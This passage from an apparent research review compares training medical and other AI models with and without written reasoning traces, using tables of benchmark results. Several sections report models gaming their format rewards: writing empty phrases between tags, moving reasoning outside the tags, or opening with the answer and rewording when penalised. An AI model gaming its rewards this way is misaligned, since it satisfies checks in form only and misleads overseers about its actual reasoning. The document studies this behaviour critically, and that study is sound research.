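These runs also roughly show how much scores vary for reasons other than thinking. On PuzzleVQA, the model's-choice version scored 4.6 points higher than the direct-answer version at 2B and 4.4 points higher at 7B, even though both answered directly every time. On CVBench at 7B, the model's-choice version reasoned almost every time and scored 1.3 points above the thinking-first version. The prompts and format rewards differed, so these gaps are not pure chance. Still, the 0.31-point gap between thinking first and direct answering at 7B on CVBench is too small to attribute to thinking.

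### What the trace does at test time

A model that thinks before answering could score lower because its thinking leads to wrong answers during the test, or because it learned less during training. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues gave the thinking-first models an empty pair of thinking tags at test time, so they had to answer immediately.

| Test | Size | Thinking first, with trace | Same model, empty tags | Direct-answer training |
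|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 2B | 70.36 | 71.72 | 76.76 |
| CVBench | 7B | 80.36 | 81.62 | 80.67 |
| MathVista | 2B | 44.90 | 41.90 | 48.80 |
| MathVista | 7B | 64.60 | 61.20 | 59.10 |
| PuzzleVQA | 2B | 52.50 | 62.90 | 70.85 |
| PuzzleVQA | 7B | 66.60 | 76.85 | 80.65 |

On CVBench at 2B, removing the trace recovered only 1.4 points of the 6.4-point deficit, so most of the deficit arose in training. On the puzzles, removing it recovered more than half of the deficit at both sizes, so the trace itself caused much of it. Li and colleagues describe the empty-tag scores on CVBench and the puzzles as still "far behind" direct-answer training. That is wrong for CVBench at 7B, where the empty tags gave the highest score of the three.

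On MathVista at 7B, the thinking-first model lost 3.4 points without its trace but still beat the model trained to answer directly by 2.1 points. Training with thinking had apparently improved the answers even when the model wrote no reasoning. The version that explains itself after answering also beat direct answering, 62.00 to 59.10, although its explanation comes too late to affect the answer. So a gain from training with thinking tags may come only partly from the reasoning that a user reads.

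Li and colleagues think that reasoning before the answer slows learning on perception and puzzle tasks. In their training curves on these tasks, the accuracy reward rose faster when the model answered first and explained later. This may be because GRPO treats every token alike, so the whole update from a one-word output applies to the answer, while most of the update from a long output applies to the wording of the trace.

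### Med-R1: eight kinds of medical image

In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without thinking on medical images. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B on OmniMedVQA, which has 88,996 multiple-choice questions about 82,059 images of eight types, from CT scans to microscope slides. The questions are of five types: identifying anatomy, diagnosing disease, grading lesions, recognising the type of image, and other biological attributes. In the direct-answer version, any text outside the answer tags reduced the accuracy reward to zero.

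Lai and colleagues trained a separate model on each of eight imaging types and tested each model on all eight. Average accuracy across the 64 results was 69.91% with thinking and 72.49% without. These averages mostly measure transfer, because 56 of the 64 results are for imaging types the model had not trained on. On those types, accuracy averaged 66.1% with thinking and 68.8% without. On the type a model had trained on, accuracy averaged 96.7% with thinking and 98.4% without.

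| Type of test image | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 66.30 | 72.19 |
| MRI | 71.67 | 74.37 |
| X-ray | 77.73 | 78.37 |
| Ultrasound | 57.31 | 54.43 |
| Dermoscopy (skin) | 72.33 | 74.73 |
| Fundus photography (retina) | 71.20 | 75.07 |
| Optical coherence tomography (OCT) | 71.96 | 76.59 |
| Microscopy | 70.80 | 74.13 |

Ultrasound is the exception to the advantage of direct answering, but only for models trained on other types of image. The model trained on MRI, for instance, scored 53.18% on ultrasound with thinking and 42.86% without. The models trained on ultrasound scored 99.86% with thinking and 100% without. A few large differences account for much of the overall advantage of direct answering. On CT images, the MRI-trained model scored 62.33% with thinking and 79.27% without, and the OCT-trained model scored 64.48% and 80.47%. Those two results, out of 64,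 account for a fifth of the average gap.

In a second experiment, Lai and colleagues trained one model on each of the five question types. The averages were closer, at 74.64% with thinking and 75.22% without. The models trained on disease diagnosis scored higher with thinking, at 81.64% compared with 80.07% without.

The diagnosis-trained model's overall advantage with thinking comes entirely from lesion grading, where it scored 73.85% with thinking and 63.76% without. Lesion grading is the smallest category, and a fifth of its questions, about 420, went into the test, so the difference is roughly 42 answers. On the other four question types, including diagnosis, the model did slightly better without thinking. The thinking tags made almost no difference on diagnosis questions. The diagnosis-trained model scored 98.25% on them with thinking and 98.30% without, while models trained on other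 question types averaged 58.0% with thinking and 58.3% without.

The training method mattered far more. After SFT, the same 2B model averaged only 54.07% across imaging types, well below both versions trained by reinforcement learning. One reason, according to *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026), is that reinforcement learning mainly makes a medical image model more likely to give, on its first attempt, a right answer it could already produce in several attempts. A model can improve in this way without writing any reasoning.

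### Why the traces shrink, and why they hurt

Unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces, Med-R1's outputs quickly became shorter during training and then fluctuated. Li and colleagues also saw responses shorten in image classification, with sharp drops at certain steps just as the accuracy reward jumped. Their 2B model often ended up writing little more than "This is a photo of" and the name of the class. On these tasks, a model can earn both the format and accuracy rewards by putting an empty phrase between the tags and giving the right label.

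Lai and colleagues attribute the harm to domain mismatch. The model learned to reason from general text and everyday images, and the training includes no examples of medical reasoning. Given a retinal scan, it applies the same general reasoning and may describe things that are not there. If this explanation is right, good medical reasoning traces would help. The larger gap on unfamiliar imaging types fits the explanation, but they did not test it by supplying better traces. It also doesn't explain why thinking hurt in the classification of cars and flowers, which should be familiar to a general model.

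Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, attribute the lower accuracy to the length of the reasoning traces. They trained the same 2B model to classify aircraft, cars, flowers and pets, and added a reward for traces within a set length range. As they raised the range from 0–20 characters to 60–80, accuracy fell on every dataset. Eighty characters is only one short sentence, so this result is weak evidence about careful reasoning over several paragraphs. Stronger evidence comes from models they trained by SFT on traces written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Training on answers alone still gave higher accuracy, which suggests that poor traces are not the whole explanation.

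A third explanation is that a model reasoning about an image must first put what it sees into words, and then tends to rely on those words more than on the image. If it misdescribes a faint shadow, the error carries through to the diagnosis. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this without training in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*. They prompted seven models either to reason step by step or to answer in a word or phrase, using five medical image benchmarks and averaging three runs. Reasoning lowered every model's average score, by 1.4 to 14.3 points. Google's commercial model Gemini-3-Flash fell from 72.13% to 67.04%.

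On one benchmark, Wu and colleagues then gave four of the models the location of the relevant region and a description of the image by an expert-level model. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 66.16% to 84.45% with reasoning, and from 71.91% to 84.35% without it. In three of the four models, the deficit from reasoning disappeared, as expected under the perception explanation. But reasoning was at most 0.2 points ahead, so these questions seem to have needed little further reasoning once the findings were in words. The expert descriptions may also have contained much of the answer.

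### One trained model, two ways of answering

Some groups trained a model only with thinking, then had it answer both with and without thinking. In *GMAI-VL-R1*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model by GRPO on 10,000 medical image questions, with rewards for accuracy and format and a penalty for repetition. They tested it on the medical part of MMMU, a university-level examination, and on GMAI-MMBench, a broader set of clinical image questions.

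| Model | Way of answering | MMMU (medical) | GMAI-MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | direct | 55.33 | 37.47 |
| Before training | reasoned | 55.33 | 40.02 |
| After training | direct | 54.67 | 45.07 |
| After training | reasoned | 57.73 | 43.14 |

After training, reasoning added four or five correct answers on the 150-question MMMU part but lost about 88 out of 4,550 on GMAI-MMBench. The loss deserves more weight because GMAI-MMBench is much larger. Before training, the model had scored higher on GMAI-MMBench with reasoning than without it. Training with thinking tags then improved direct answers by 7.6 points and reasoned answers by 3.1, which resembles the MathVista result at 7B. Su and colleagues found that some reasoning traces became so long or repetitive that the model never reached a final answer.

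*MedReason-R1* (2025) reports almost no difference for a 7B model trained to diagnose from CT scans, which scored 52.18% with thinking and 51.68% without. In the same comparison, two larger models without this training did better with thinking. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 25.43% with thinking and 13.65% without, and the 72B version scored 21.42% and 16.26%. Both models scored poorly either way, so they may have gained from thinking mainly because they handled the direct-answer format badly.

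*Think Before You Locate* (2026) tests a supervised model that reasons before drawing a box around a structure in a medical image. Forcing the model to draw the box immediately lowered the share of acceptable boxes by 3.7 percentage points, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.3. However, the model had learned to reason first, so the test removed a step it relied on. A model trained from the start to draw boxes directly might have done as well as this one. Comparisons at test time cannot settle that, so the paired training runs matter more.

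### Few samples, short traces and single runs

Several weaknesses in the paired runs could have hurt the thinking versions' performance. In Med-R1 and most of Li and colleagues' experiments, the model generated only four outputs per question. If each output has a 20% chance of being right, all four are wrong 41% of the time, and the accuracy reward then provides no training signal. With sixteen outputs, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this happens less than 3% of the time. Direct-answer training has the same problem, but a model that must produce a good reasoning trace as well as a good answer probably needs more attempts.

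Li and colleagues also limited responses to 512 tokens in mathematics and 1,024 elsewhere, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces ran to thousands of tokens. Neither team gave the model any reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. A 2B model has little useful reasoning to reinforce, and Li and colleagues found that even a 7B model produced traces that contradicted its answers. Both teams' experiments show what happens when small models have to learn to write short traces without examples.

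Besides producing a trace, the thinking version has a different prompt and an additional format reward. In Med-R1, its answer could count as correct if it began with the right letter, while the direct-answer version had to produce the letter alone. This leniency should have favoured the thinking version, so it cannot explain why the thinking version did worse.

Multiple-choice answers make the task easier than real diagnosis. In one published Med-R1 case, the image is an abdominal CT scan and the options are pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis (urinary stones) and osteoporosis. In its trace, the model writes that the abnormality is "not immediately clear", then chooses urolithiasis, which is correct. Recognising the abdomen is enough to rule out pneumonia and sinusitis, so the model could have eliminated two of the four options without finding a stone. Reasoning might matter more without a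 list of options. Li and colleagues tested this on five of their photograph collections, and direct answering still scored higher on average (74.4% against 73.0%), though it scored lower on two of the five.

Neither team reports repeated training runs. Li and colleagues used one random seed for their classification experiments, and Lai and colleagues give one figure per model, so differences of one or two points could reverse in another run. The broad pattern is better supported because Li and colleagues also found it in other models. Direct answering scored higher than thinking on CVBench, by 2.0 points with InternVL-2.5-1B, 0.4 with InternVL-2.5-4B and 3.1 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

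### Larger models

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, avoided several of these weaknesses. They used an 8B model that writes chest X-ray reports and marks findings with boxes, so the answers are not multiple choice. They first trained it by SFT on a large set of X-ray examples. For the thinking version, they added about 28,000 examples whose reasoning a 235B model had written after seeing the correct answer. They then trained both versions with GRPO, using eight outputs per prompt and a reward for the quality of the final answer.

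A program scores the diagnoses in each report by extracting 14 possible findings and comparing them with the reference. The resulting F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented findings, was 57.0 without thinking and 56.3 with it. When every finding counted equally, however rare, the scores were 33.4 and 33.6. Reinforcement learning had raised the first F1 score from 49.0, so training again had a much larger effect than thinking. On marking abnormalities with boxes, the version without thinking scored 45.9 and the thinking version scored 43.9. The thinking version's reward also rose more slowly during training, but it eventually caught up.

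Gundersen and colleagues repeated the comparison without the X-ray SFT, starting from the thinking and non-thinking versions of the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. The gap was wider, with direct answering scoring 47.4 against 44.4 for findings and 36.0 against 27.6 for boxes. This fits Lai and colleagues' view that reasoning does more harm in an unfamiliar domain. But training on the 28,000 medical traces only brought the thinking version level with direct answering. Those traces may have been poor training data, since their author already knew the answer and only had to justify it. Gundersen and colleagues also tried traces written without the answer, and thinking still did not outperform direct answering.

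*VITAL* (2026) reports the largest gain from thinking, in a comparison of two models of the same size that used only supervised training. On questions like those in the training set, the model trained to write out its reasoning scored 67.87%, while the one trained on answers alone scored 45.47%. On a separate hospital test set that neither had trained on, the reasoning model scored lower, at 54.10% against 56.60%. The researchers suspect that the reasoning model had learned the wording of the training traces. The second result matters more to a hospital, which would use the model on patients who were not in the training set.

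There is less evidence for models above 8B parameters. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B on 720 cases under five conditions. The non-thinking version scored higher in four of them, and the difference never exceeded 2.4 points. However, the developer trained the two versions differently, so this is not a paired experiment. *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32B model by reinforcement learning on medical questions and ran each evaluation three times, with almost identical scores. But all its training variants reason before answering, so the results cannot show whether a model of that size needs the reasoning trace.

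## Training with and without reasoning on written cases and records

Results on written cases and records are mixed, although text ought to suit a reasoning trace better than images do. The findings are already in words, so the model cannot misdescribe an image, and the diagnosis often depends on several findings together. Models that reasoned first did better on examination questions, and also on case descriptions if they finished reasoning. On hospital records, models that answered directly did about as well or better. Almost all of these comparisons change something besides the trace, so they are weaker evidence than the paired image experiments.

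### Three lengths of reasoning

HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, came out in December 2024, shortly before DeepSeek-R1. For *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) collected 40,000 difficult multiple-choice questions from medical examinations and rewrote each as an open question with a single correct answer. They used half for SFT and half for reinforcement learning with PPO. A disease can have several names, so GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct. In a manual check of judgements from the reinforcement learning stage, GPT-4o was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a program that looked for the exact reference answer. The reward was the same as in ClinicalGPT-R1, so even a correct answer received no reward if the model had not thought first.

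GPT-4o also wrote the SFT examples. When its first answer to a question was wrong, it tried a new approach, went back a step, or checked and corrected its work. Once it reached the right answer, it rewrote the whole search as one continuous trace and added a final response. Chen and colleagues then trained an 8B model in three ways: on the final responses alone, on GPT-4o's first attempts, and on the full traces with their responses. They followed each with reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages over five medical benchmarks.

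| SFT examples | Average output (tokens) | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct response | 82 | 61.18 | 62.24 | 1.1 |
| Short reasoning | 281 | 60.98 | 63.58 | 2.6 |
| Long reasoning | 712 | 63.00 | 66.56 | 3.6 |

The gain from reinforcement learning grew with the length of the reasoning, and the long-reasoning model finished 4.3 points ahead of the direct one. But the three models had been trained on different data before reinforcement learning began. The long-reasoning model was already 1.8 points ahead at that stage, and a model that starts ahead may gain more from the same reward.

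The long examples also contain several times as much medical text from a stronger model, so the 8B model could have learned more facts from them. Another of Chen and colleagues' runs suggests that the added text matters. The 8B model averaged 58.4 before any training and 58.2 after training on the original multiple-choice questions with only the correct option as output. Training on the direct responses, which are only a few sentences long, brought the average to 61.2.

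The long traces also differ from the short ones in content, because they include GPT-4o's corrections of its own mistakes. The one-point difference between the two reasoning models' gains comes mostly from a single benchmark, MedMCQA, where reinforcement learning lowered the short-reasoning model's score by 0.8 points and raised the long-reasoning model's by 2.5. On the hardest benchmark, GPQA, their gains were almost identical, at 6.4 and 6.5 points, while the direct model gained 1.1. So some reasoning may help reinforcement learning, but these results are weak evidence that long reasoning helps more than short.

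### Shortcuts inside the required format

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, used reinforcement learning without SFT. They trained a 3B base model, which had no prior training in following instructions, on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. The reward was −1 for an output without valid tags, 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. For comparison, they separately trained the same base model with SFT to give the answer directly.

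On 1,273 new questions from the same source, the two models had similar accuracy. On 818 health questions from a different benchmark, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 8 points higher. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning. However, the two models differ in training method as well as in whether they write a trace. Med-R1's direct-answer version did far better than SFT on unfamiliar images, so reinforcement learning could account for the 8 points even without a trace.

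The model's outputs during training give another reason for doubt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues divide them into six stages:

1. The model reasons briefly but ignores the required tags.
2. It uses the tags and writes at length.
3. It keeps the tags and becomes more concise.
4. The trace shrinks sharply and opens with the answer, for example "The correct answer is C", followed by a justification.
5. The reasoning moves in front of the opening thinking tag.
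6. The reasoning returns to its place between the tags, although some outputs still take shortcuts.

In an example from the fifth stage, the patient has pain in the upper right abdomen. The model writes that it will go through the options step by step, and does so before the thinking tags. Between the tags it writes only "Obstruction of the cystic duct". The answer, E, is in the correct format and earns the full reward if it matches the key. A rule like Patho-R1's, which allows no text outside the tags, would have prevented this.

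Opening with the answer is harder to prevent. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues penalised it, the model used other wordings that gave the answer away early. They saw the same pattern in a 7B model. They never saw the model check and revise its answer, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in mathematics. If a trace opens with the answer and the model never revises it, the rest of the trace cannot have improved the answer.

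### Hospital billing codes: when answering first works better

Stating an answer first may even work better for some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) introduces DRG-Sapphire, a 7B model that assigns diagnosis-related groups, the codes that determine how much a US hospital receives for a patient's stay. Each stay gets exactly one of more than 700 codes, based on the main diagnosis or procedure and on whether the patient also had a complication or other illness that made care more demanding. The model reads the doctors' summary of the stay, so it does not have to diagnose the patient from raw findings, but it must decide which condition mattered most and how serious the others were.

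The researchers used GRPO with eight outputs per case. An output with the wrong format lost 2 points. In the basic version of the accuracy reward, the correct code earned 2 points, a code with only the main diagnosis right earned 1.5, and an invalid code lost 1.5. In the SFT examples, the code came either after the reasoning that led to it or at the start of the trace. During reinforcement learning, the model usually converged on stating the code first, inside the thinking tags, and then explaining it.

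The researchers tried two ways of making the model reason more deliberately. In one, they deducted 0.5 from the reward if a code appeared in the first 50 tokens of the trace. In the other, they rewrote the SFT examples so that the model would compare three candidate codes before choosing. Both methods changed the model's behaviour as intended but lowered its accuracy on the 26,244 test cases.

| Style of trace | Single-attempt accuracy | Right at least once in eight attempts |
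|---|---|---|
| No intervention (mostly code first) | 38.5% | 48.2% |
| Reasoning first | 35.5% | 52.2% |
| Three candidates compared | 30.2% | 47.3% |

The researchers suggest that the model contains information about codes that it can use directly but cannot easily express as steps. Poor training examples could also explain the result. The untrained 7B model wrote the SFT traces from prompts that gave it the correct code and instructed it to write as if the code were unknown. An expert found that these traces followed a sensible order but often misstated facts, such as whether a condition counts as a complication. A model will repeat these errors if it relies on such reasoning to choose a code, but it can ignore them if it names the code first.

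One printed trace contains such an error. The patient had chest pain that looked like a heart attack but turned out to be myopericarditis, an inflammation of the heart. The reasoning-first model counts the inflammation as both the main diagnosis and the complication, although a complication is by definition a secondary condition. It still reaches the same code as the version that answers first. Four physicians reviewed 30 of the final model's outputs and gave its explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and accuracy.

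The loss from comparing three candidates is large. The 3-point loss from reasoning first is less certain, because each figure comes from one training run and routine changes to the loss function moved accuracy by 1 or 2 points. But a comparison with a classifier that wrote no text also suggests that writing out reasoning adds little accuracy. That classifier, DRG-LLaMA, was the best earlier system and scored 53.9%. DRG-Sapphire, which writes explanations, reached 54.8% after training on five times as much data as in the table. Hospitals might still value the explanations.

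### More right first attempts, fewer right answers in eight

Reinforcement learning made DRG-Sapphire more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find the correct code within eight attempts. After SFT on half of the full training data, single-attempt accuracy was 44.6%, and the model found the correct code within eight attempts in 75.3% of cases. After GRPO on the other half, single-attempt accuracy rose to 52.8%, while the eight-attempt rate fell to 64.2%.

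Both changes follow if training concentrates the model on the answers it already favours. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer to a case on one attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in eight is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

If a model has a $p=0.8$ chance of diagnosing one case correctly in a single attempt and a $p=0.2$ chance for another, its average single-attempt accuracy is 50%. Its chances of at least one correct diagnosis in eight attempts are almost 100% and 83%, an average of about 92%. If training raises the first $p$ to 1 and lowers the second to 0.1, single-attempt accuracy rises to 55%, but the chance over eight attempts falls to 57% for the second case, and the eight-attempt average falls to 78%.

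GRPO tends to produce this pattern because it can reinforce only answers that the model samples. A code to which the model assigns low probability seldom appears among the eight outputs, while training on other cases makes the common codes more probable.

Majority voting confirms that most of the improvement was of this kind. The most frequent of eight answers from the SFT model was correct in 50.9% of cases, so voting alone would have provided 6.3 of the 8.2 points that GRPO added. The researchers argue that the loss of variety doesn't matter because a hospital uses only the first answer. That is reasonable for billing, but the loss matters more to a doctor who wants a list of possible diagnoses, because for some patients the list no longer includes the right one.

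The problem is worse when a patient has several correct diagnoses. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, trained a 1.7B model to predict which diagnoses a patient would receive at the next hospital visit. Each output named one diagnosis and earned a reward of 1 if it was correct, so sixteen correct outputs earned the same total whether they all named one common disease or each named a different one. The number of different correct diagnoses per group of outputs rose from 2.18 to 2.86 early in training, then fell to 1.52. The model's weighted F1, the average of each diagnosis's F1 score weighted by how common the diagnosis is, fell from 23.57 to 18.88. When the researchers divided the reward for each correct diagnosis by the number of outputs that named it, weighted F1 rose to 25.41 instead.

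### What the model must know before reinforcement learning

Without SFT, the models in the billing study soon learned the required format and earned the reward for it, but they didn't learn the task because they produced no correct codes for reinforcement learning to reward. With SFT, accuracy after GRPO rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of SFT examples, from 38.5% with about 2,400 examples to 52.8% with about 118,000, an average of about 2.5 points per doubling. The best model used 90% of the data for SFT and 10% for reinforcement learning.

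Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to predict when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is necessary. They trained a 3B model on medical calculations from patient notes, such as risk scores and drug doses. Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 9.74% to 41.26%. With SFT on about 2,000 worked examples beforehand, accuracy reached 51.96%.

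The gains varied widely around the average across the seven types of calculation. On physical measurements, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 15.83% to 86.25%. On dose conversion, accuracy stayed at 7.5%. The untrained model had found the right dose within twelve attempts for only 3.4% of training questions, so the reward was almost always zero. After SFT, accuracy on dose conversion was 75%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 80%. Across the seven types, the untrained model's success within twelve attempts explained 91% of the variation in the gain from reinforcement learning. This result rests on only seven data points, but a group can measure the untrained model's success rate with little effort before training.

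Reinforcement learning without SFT can make a model worse. In *CAREAgent*, Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to write clinical orders, such as a drug with its dose or a further test. Writing orders comes after diagnosis, and a correct output usually contains several. The reward weighted format at 0.1, the soundness of the reasoning at 0.3 and the answer at 0.6. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three runs.

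| Training | MedChain | Private hospital data | ClinicalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.22 | 19.56 | 17.68 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 25.83 | 16.22 | 18.64 |
| SFT only | 29.99 | 23.24 | 28.29 |
| Both | 31.75 | 23.75 | 31.86 |

On MedChain, reinforcement learning alone lowered F1 by 2.39 points. Hou and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's limited medical knowledge. Their choice of data probably also contributed, because they kept the easier cases for SFT and used the 3,509 hardest for reinforcement learning. With only four outputs per case, an untrained model would often have had no correct answer to learn from. Reinforcement learning alone did improve results on ClinicalBench, which they did not use in training, but by much less than the 10.6 points from SFT.

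In all three studies, the SFT examples supplied both reasoning and medical knowledge. Gains credited to "reasoning" may therefore have come more from the added knowledge than from learning to write a reasoning trace.

### Comparisons from 2026

A direct test of the effect of reasoning would train one text model twice by reinforcement learning, from the same starting point, with and without a reasoning trace. Few studies come close, and no 2026 study of diagnosis from written cases or records appears to have done this. The design isn't difficult, and *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a 1B model both ways with the same data and settings, but it used supervised fine-tuning and its task was checking whether claims are true.

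*GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers the closest comparison on patient records. Its 1.7B model reads a compressed version of a patient's medical codes and predicts death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, or readmission within 30 days. These are outcomes rather than diagnoses, but predicting them also requires weighing many findings. One version of the model answers yes or no directly. The other, trained with SFT and then GRPO, lists evidence from the record and reasons about it before answering.

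They measured performance mainly by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. The direct version averaged 0.873 and the reasoning version 0.866. The gap was wider on a second measure, AUPRC (0.524 and 0.482), which depends more on how many of the patients flagged as high-risk have the outcome. The reasoning version did slightly better on readmission and worse on the other two outcomes. Only the reasoning version was trained with reinforcement learning. Its figures come from a single training run, so the small AUROC gap could easily change in another run.

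After SFT alone, the reasoning version scored only 0.658, and 99.8% of its probabilities were below 2% or above 98%, as if the trace had already determined the answer. Such a model cannot be used to tell which of two high-risk patients is in more danger, a drawback of reasoning that a count of correct answers would not show. GRPO reduced the share of these extreme probabilities to 31%.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues report the opposite result for their next-visit model. It scored 27.58 in weighted F1 with thinking and 25.09 without on one set of hospital records, and 26.62 and 24.58 on another. But only the thinking version had gone through reinforcement learning, and it also combined the predictions from several traces. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored lower with thinking (23.57) than without (25.09) on the first set of records. It is unknown whether the same training would have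 improved the direct answers as much.

Training on reasoning traces can improve direct answers. When Zhang, Fang and colleagues trained the model to reason before naming a diagnosis, its F1 when answering without thinking rose from 20.64 to 25.09. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect on mathematics problems with figures.

The clearest advantage for thinking comes from a larger model. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) trained a 31B model on maternal and child health, using SFT on reasoning examples and then reinforcement learning. They tested it on 217 pairs of similar case descriptions with different diagnoses. The model must get both cases in a pair right.

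The model solved 53.5% of the pairs with thinking off and 45.2% with thinking on and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The score fell because the model gave no usable answer in 94 of the 434 cases. Most of these reasoning traces reached the limit, often while repeating the same conclusion. When Adewuyi and colleagues closed the unfinished traces and asked for the answer, the score rose to 63.6%, ten points above the score with thinking off.

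So the same traces made the model look eight points worse or ten points better, depending on what happened when it reached its output limit. Reinforcement learning did not reduce the number of failures, which was 93 before it and 94 after. The reward had no penalty for length or repetition, and part of it counted findings mentioned anywhere in the output, so an overlong output could lose little reward.

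The ten-point gain is the best evidence that a reasoning trace can help with written cases, particularly since small details separate the two diagnoses in each pair. But the comparison turned off thinking in a model trained to use it, so, as with the model that drew boxes on medical images, it doesn't show how well a model trained to answer directly would have done. The thinking condition also had more than three times as many tokens to work with.

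## Comparisons with other reasoning models

Some groups argue for training a model to reason by showing that theirs scores far higher than well-known reasoning models on the same cases, sometimes by 60 points. But all of these models write a reasoning trace before answering, so having a trace can't explain the lead. The group's model has usually also been trained on cases from the same source as the test, while the others haven't been trained on the task.

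### A 62-point lead on network faults

Sana and colleagues report one of the largest leads. Their 32B model found the right cause in 95.86% of TeleLogs test cases, compared with 33.77% for Qwen3-32B, 33.62% for QwQ-32B, and 29.42% for a 70B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Random guessing among eight causes would score 12.5%.

In the sample case, the eight candidates are:

1. The serving cell's antenna tilts down too far, so coverage is weak at a distance.
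2. The serving cell's coverage extends beyond 1 km.
3. A neighbouring cell offers higher throughput.
4. Cells at other base stations interfere on the same frequency.
5. The phone switches cells too often.
6. Two cells' identity numbers clash, because they leave the same remainder when divided by 30.
7. The vehicle exceeds 40 km/h.
8. The phone gets fewer than 160 resource blocks on average.

The trained model analyses the measurements, considers each candidate in turn, names the most likely one, and finishes with a short summary. It learned this format during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from correct attempts by Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, which are also the models it is compared with. The SFT examples therefore cover only cases that at least one of those two models could solve. The new model then trained further using the correct answers, which the other two never had.

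QwQ-32B helps to show how much training on TeleLogs itself matters. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMedEval*, describe it as a version of Qwen2.5-32B that Alibaba trained to reason by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct outcomes. Sana and colleagues started from the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 18.85% on TeleLogs. QwQ-32B, with its general training in reasoning, scored about 15 points higher. Reinforcement learning on TeleLogs, without supervised fine-tuning, raised the instruction-following model's score by 72 points.

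The comparison lacks the controls needed to isolate the effect of the reasoning trace. Sana and colleagues did not train QwQ-32B on TeleLogs or train any model to give only the number. They also compared only language models. Several of the causes can be identified with a threshold or simple arithmetic, so a decision tree (a program that learns a sequence of yes-or-no tests) might do well on these simulated cases without a reasoning trace. The evidence has the same gap when a 2B-parameter model such as Med-R1 beats general models with 72B parameters.

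### What each stage of training added

Sana and colleagues did test the two training stages separately. The figures are percentage accuracy.

| Size | Untrained | SFT only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.25 | 19.6 | 19.79 | 80.41 or 87.56 |
| 7B | 12.05 | 48.43 | 39.2 | 87.01 |
| 32B | 18.85 | 49.45 | 91.32 | 95.86 |

The paper reports two scores for the 1.5B model, 80.41% in the text and 87.56% in the results table. The text also describes reinforcement learning alone as more helpful than SFT alone at 7B, but the paper's results show the opposite. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern.

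At 32B, nearly all of the accuracy gain came from reinforcement learning. The model reached 91.32% without SFT on three-task traces, so the format cannot explain most of its lead over the rival models. Adding SFT before reinforcement learning cut the error rate by about half, from 8.7% to 4.1%. With SFT alone, the model was wrong about half the time, even though every trace it was trained on ended in the right answer.

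The smaller models needed both stages. Unlike the untrained models in the hospital billing study, they did receive rewards. Even a model that guesses at random among eight causes will get at least one right answer in 66% of its groups of eight outputs ($1-0.875^8$). But most of those right answers would be lucky guesses that follow worthless reasoning. SFT probably helped by making right answers depend more on the measurements, so rewards went to useful traces more often. Sana and colleagues did not test this explanation.

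### Shuffled labels and tables

A model could also score well by learning quirks of the test, such as where a table usually appears in the prompt. To check for this, Sana and colleagues renumbered the causes, reordered the tables and changed other superficial features.

| Model | Original test | Shuffled test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 1.5B | 87.56 | 75.90 | 11.7 |
| Trained 7B | 87.01 | 77.95 | 9.1 |
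| Trained 32B | 95.86 | 93.23 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.77 | 31.37 | 2.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.62 | 32.14 | 1.5 |

The two smaller models had come to depend on the original layout for some of their answers. The 1.5B model lost more than one in eight of its correct diagnoses. The 32B model lost about as many points as Qwen3-32B, which was not trained on TeleLogs and so could not have memorised the layout.

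Sana and colleagues conclude that their models learned "robust causal reasoning strategies". For the 32B model, the test on shuffled cases rules out simple memorisation of positions and labels. It doesn't establish that the reasoning is causal, because a model that had learned eight threshold rules, and whose answers didn't depend on its reasoning trace, would also pass. The shuffled cases also come from the same simulator and have the same eight causes, while a real network has other faults, and sometimes two at once.

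### A right diagnosis from a partly wrong trace

The paper prints one complete reasoning trace beside the data for the case, so readers can check the reasoning line by line. In this case, the phone should have moved from cell 919 to cell 737 earlier.

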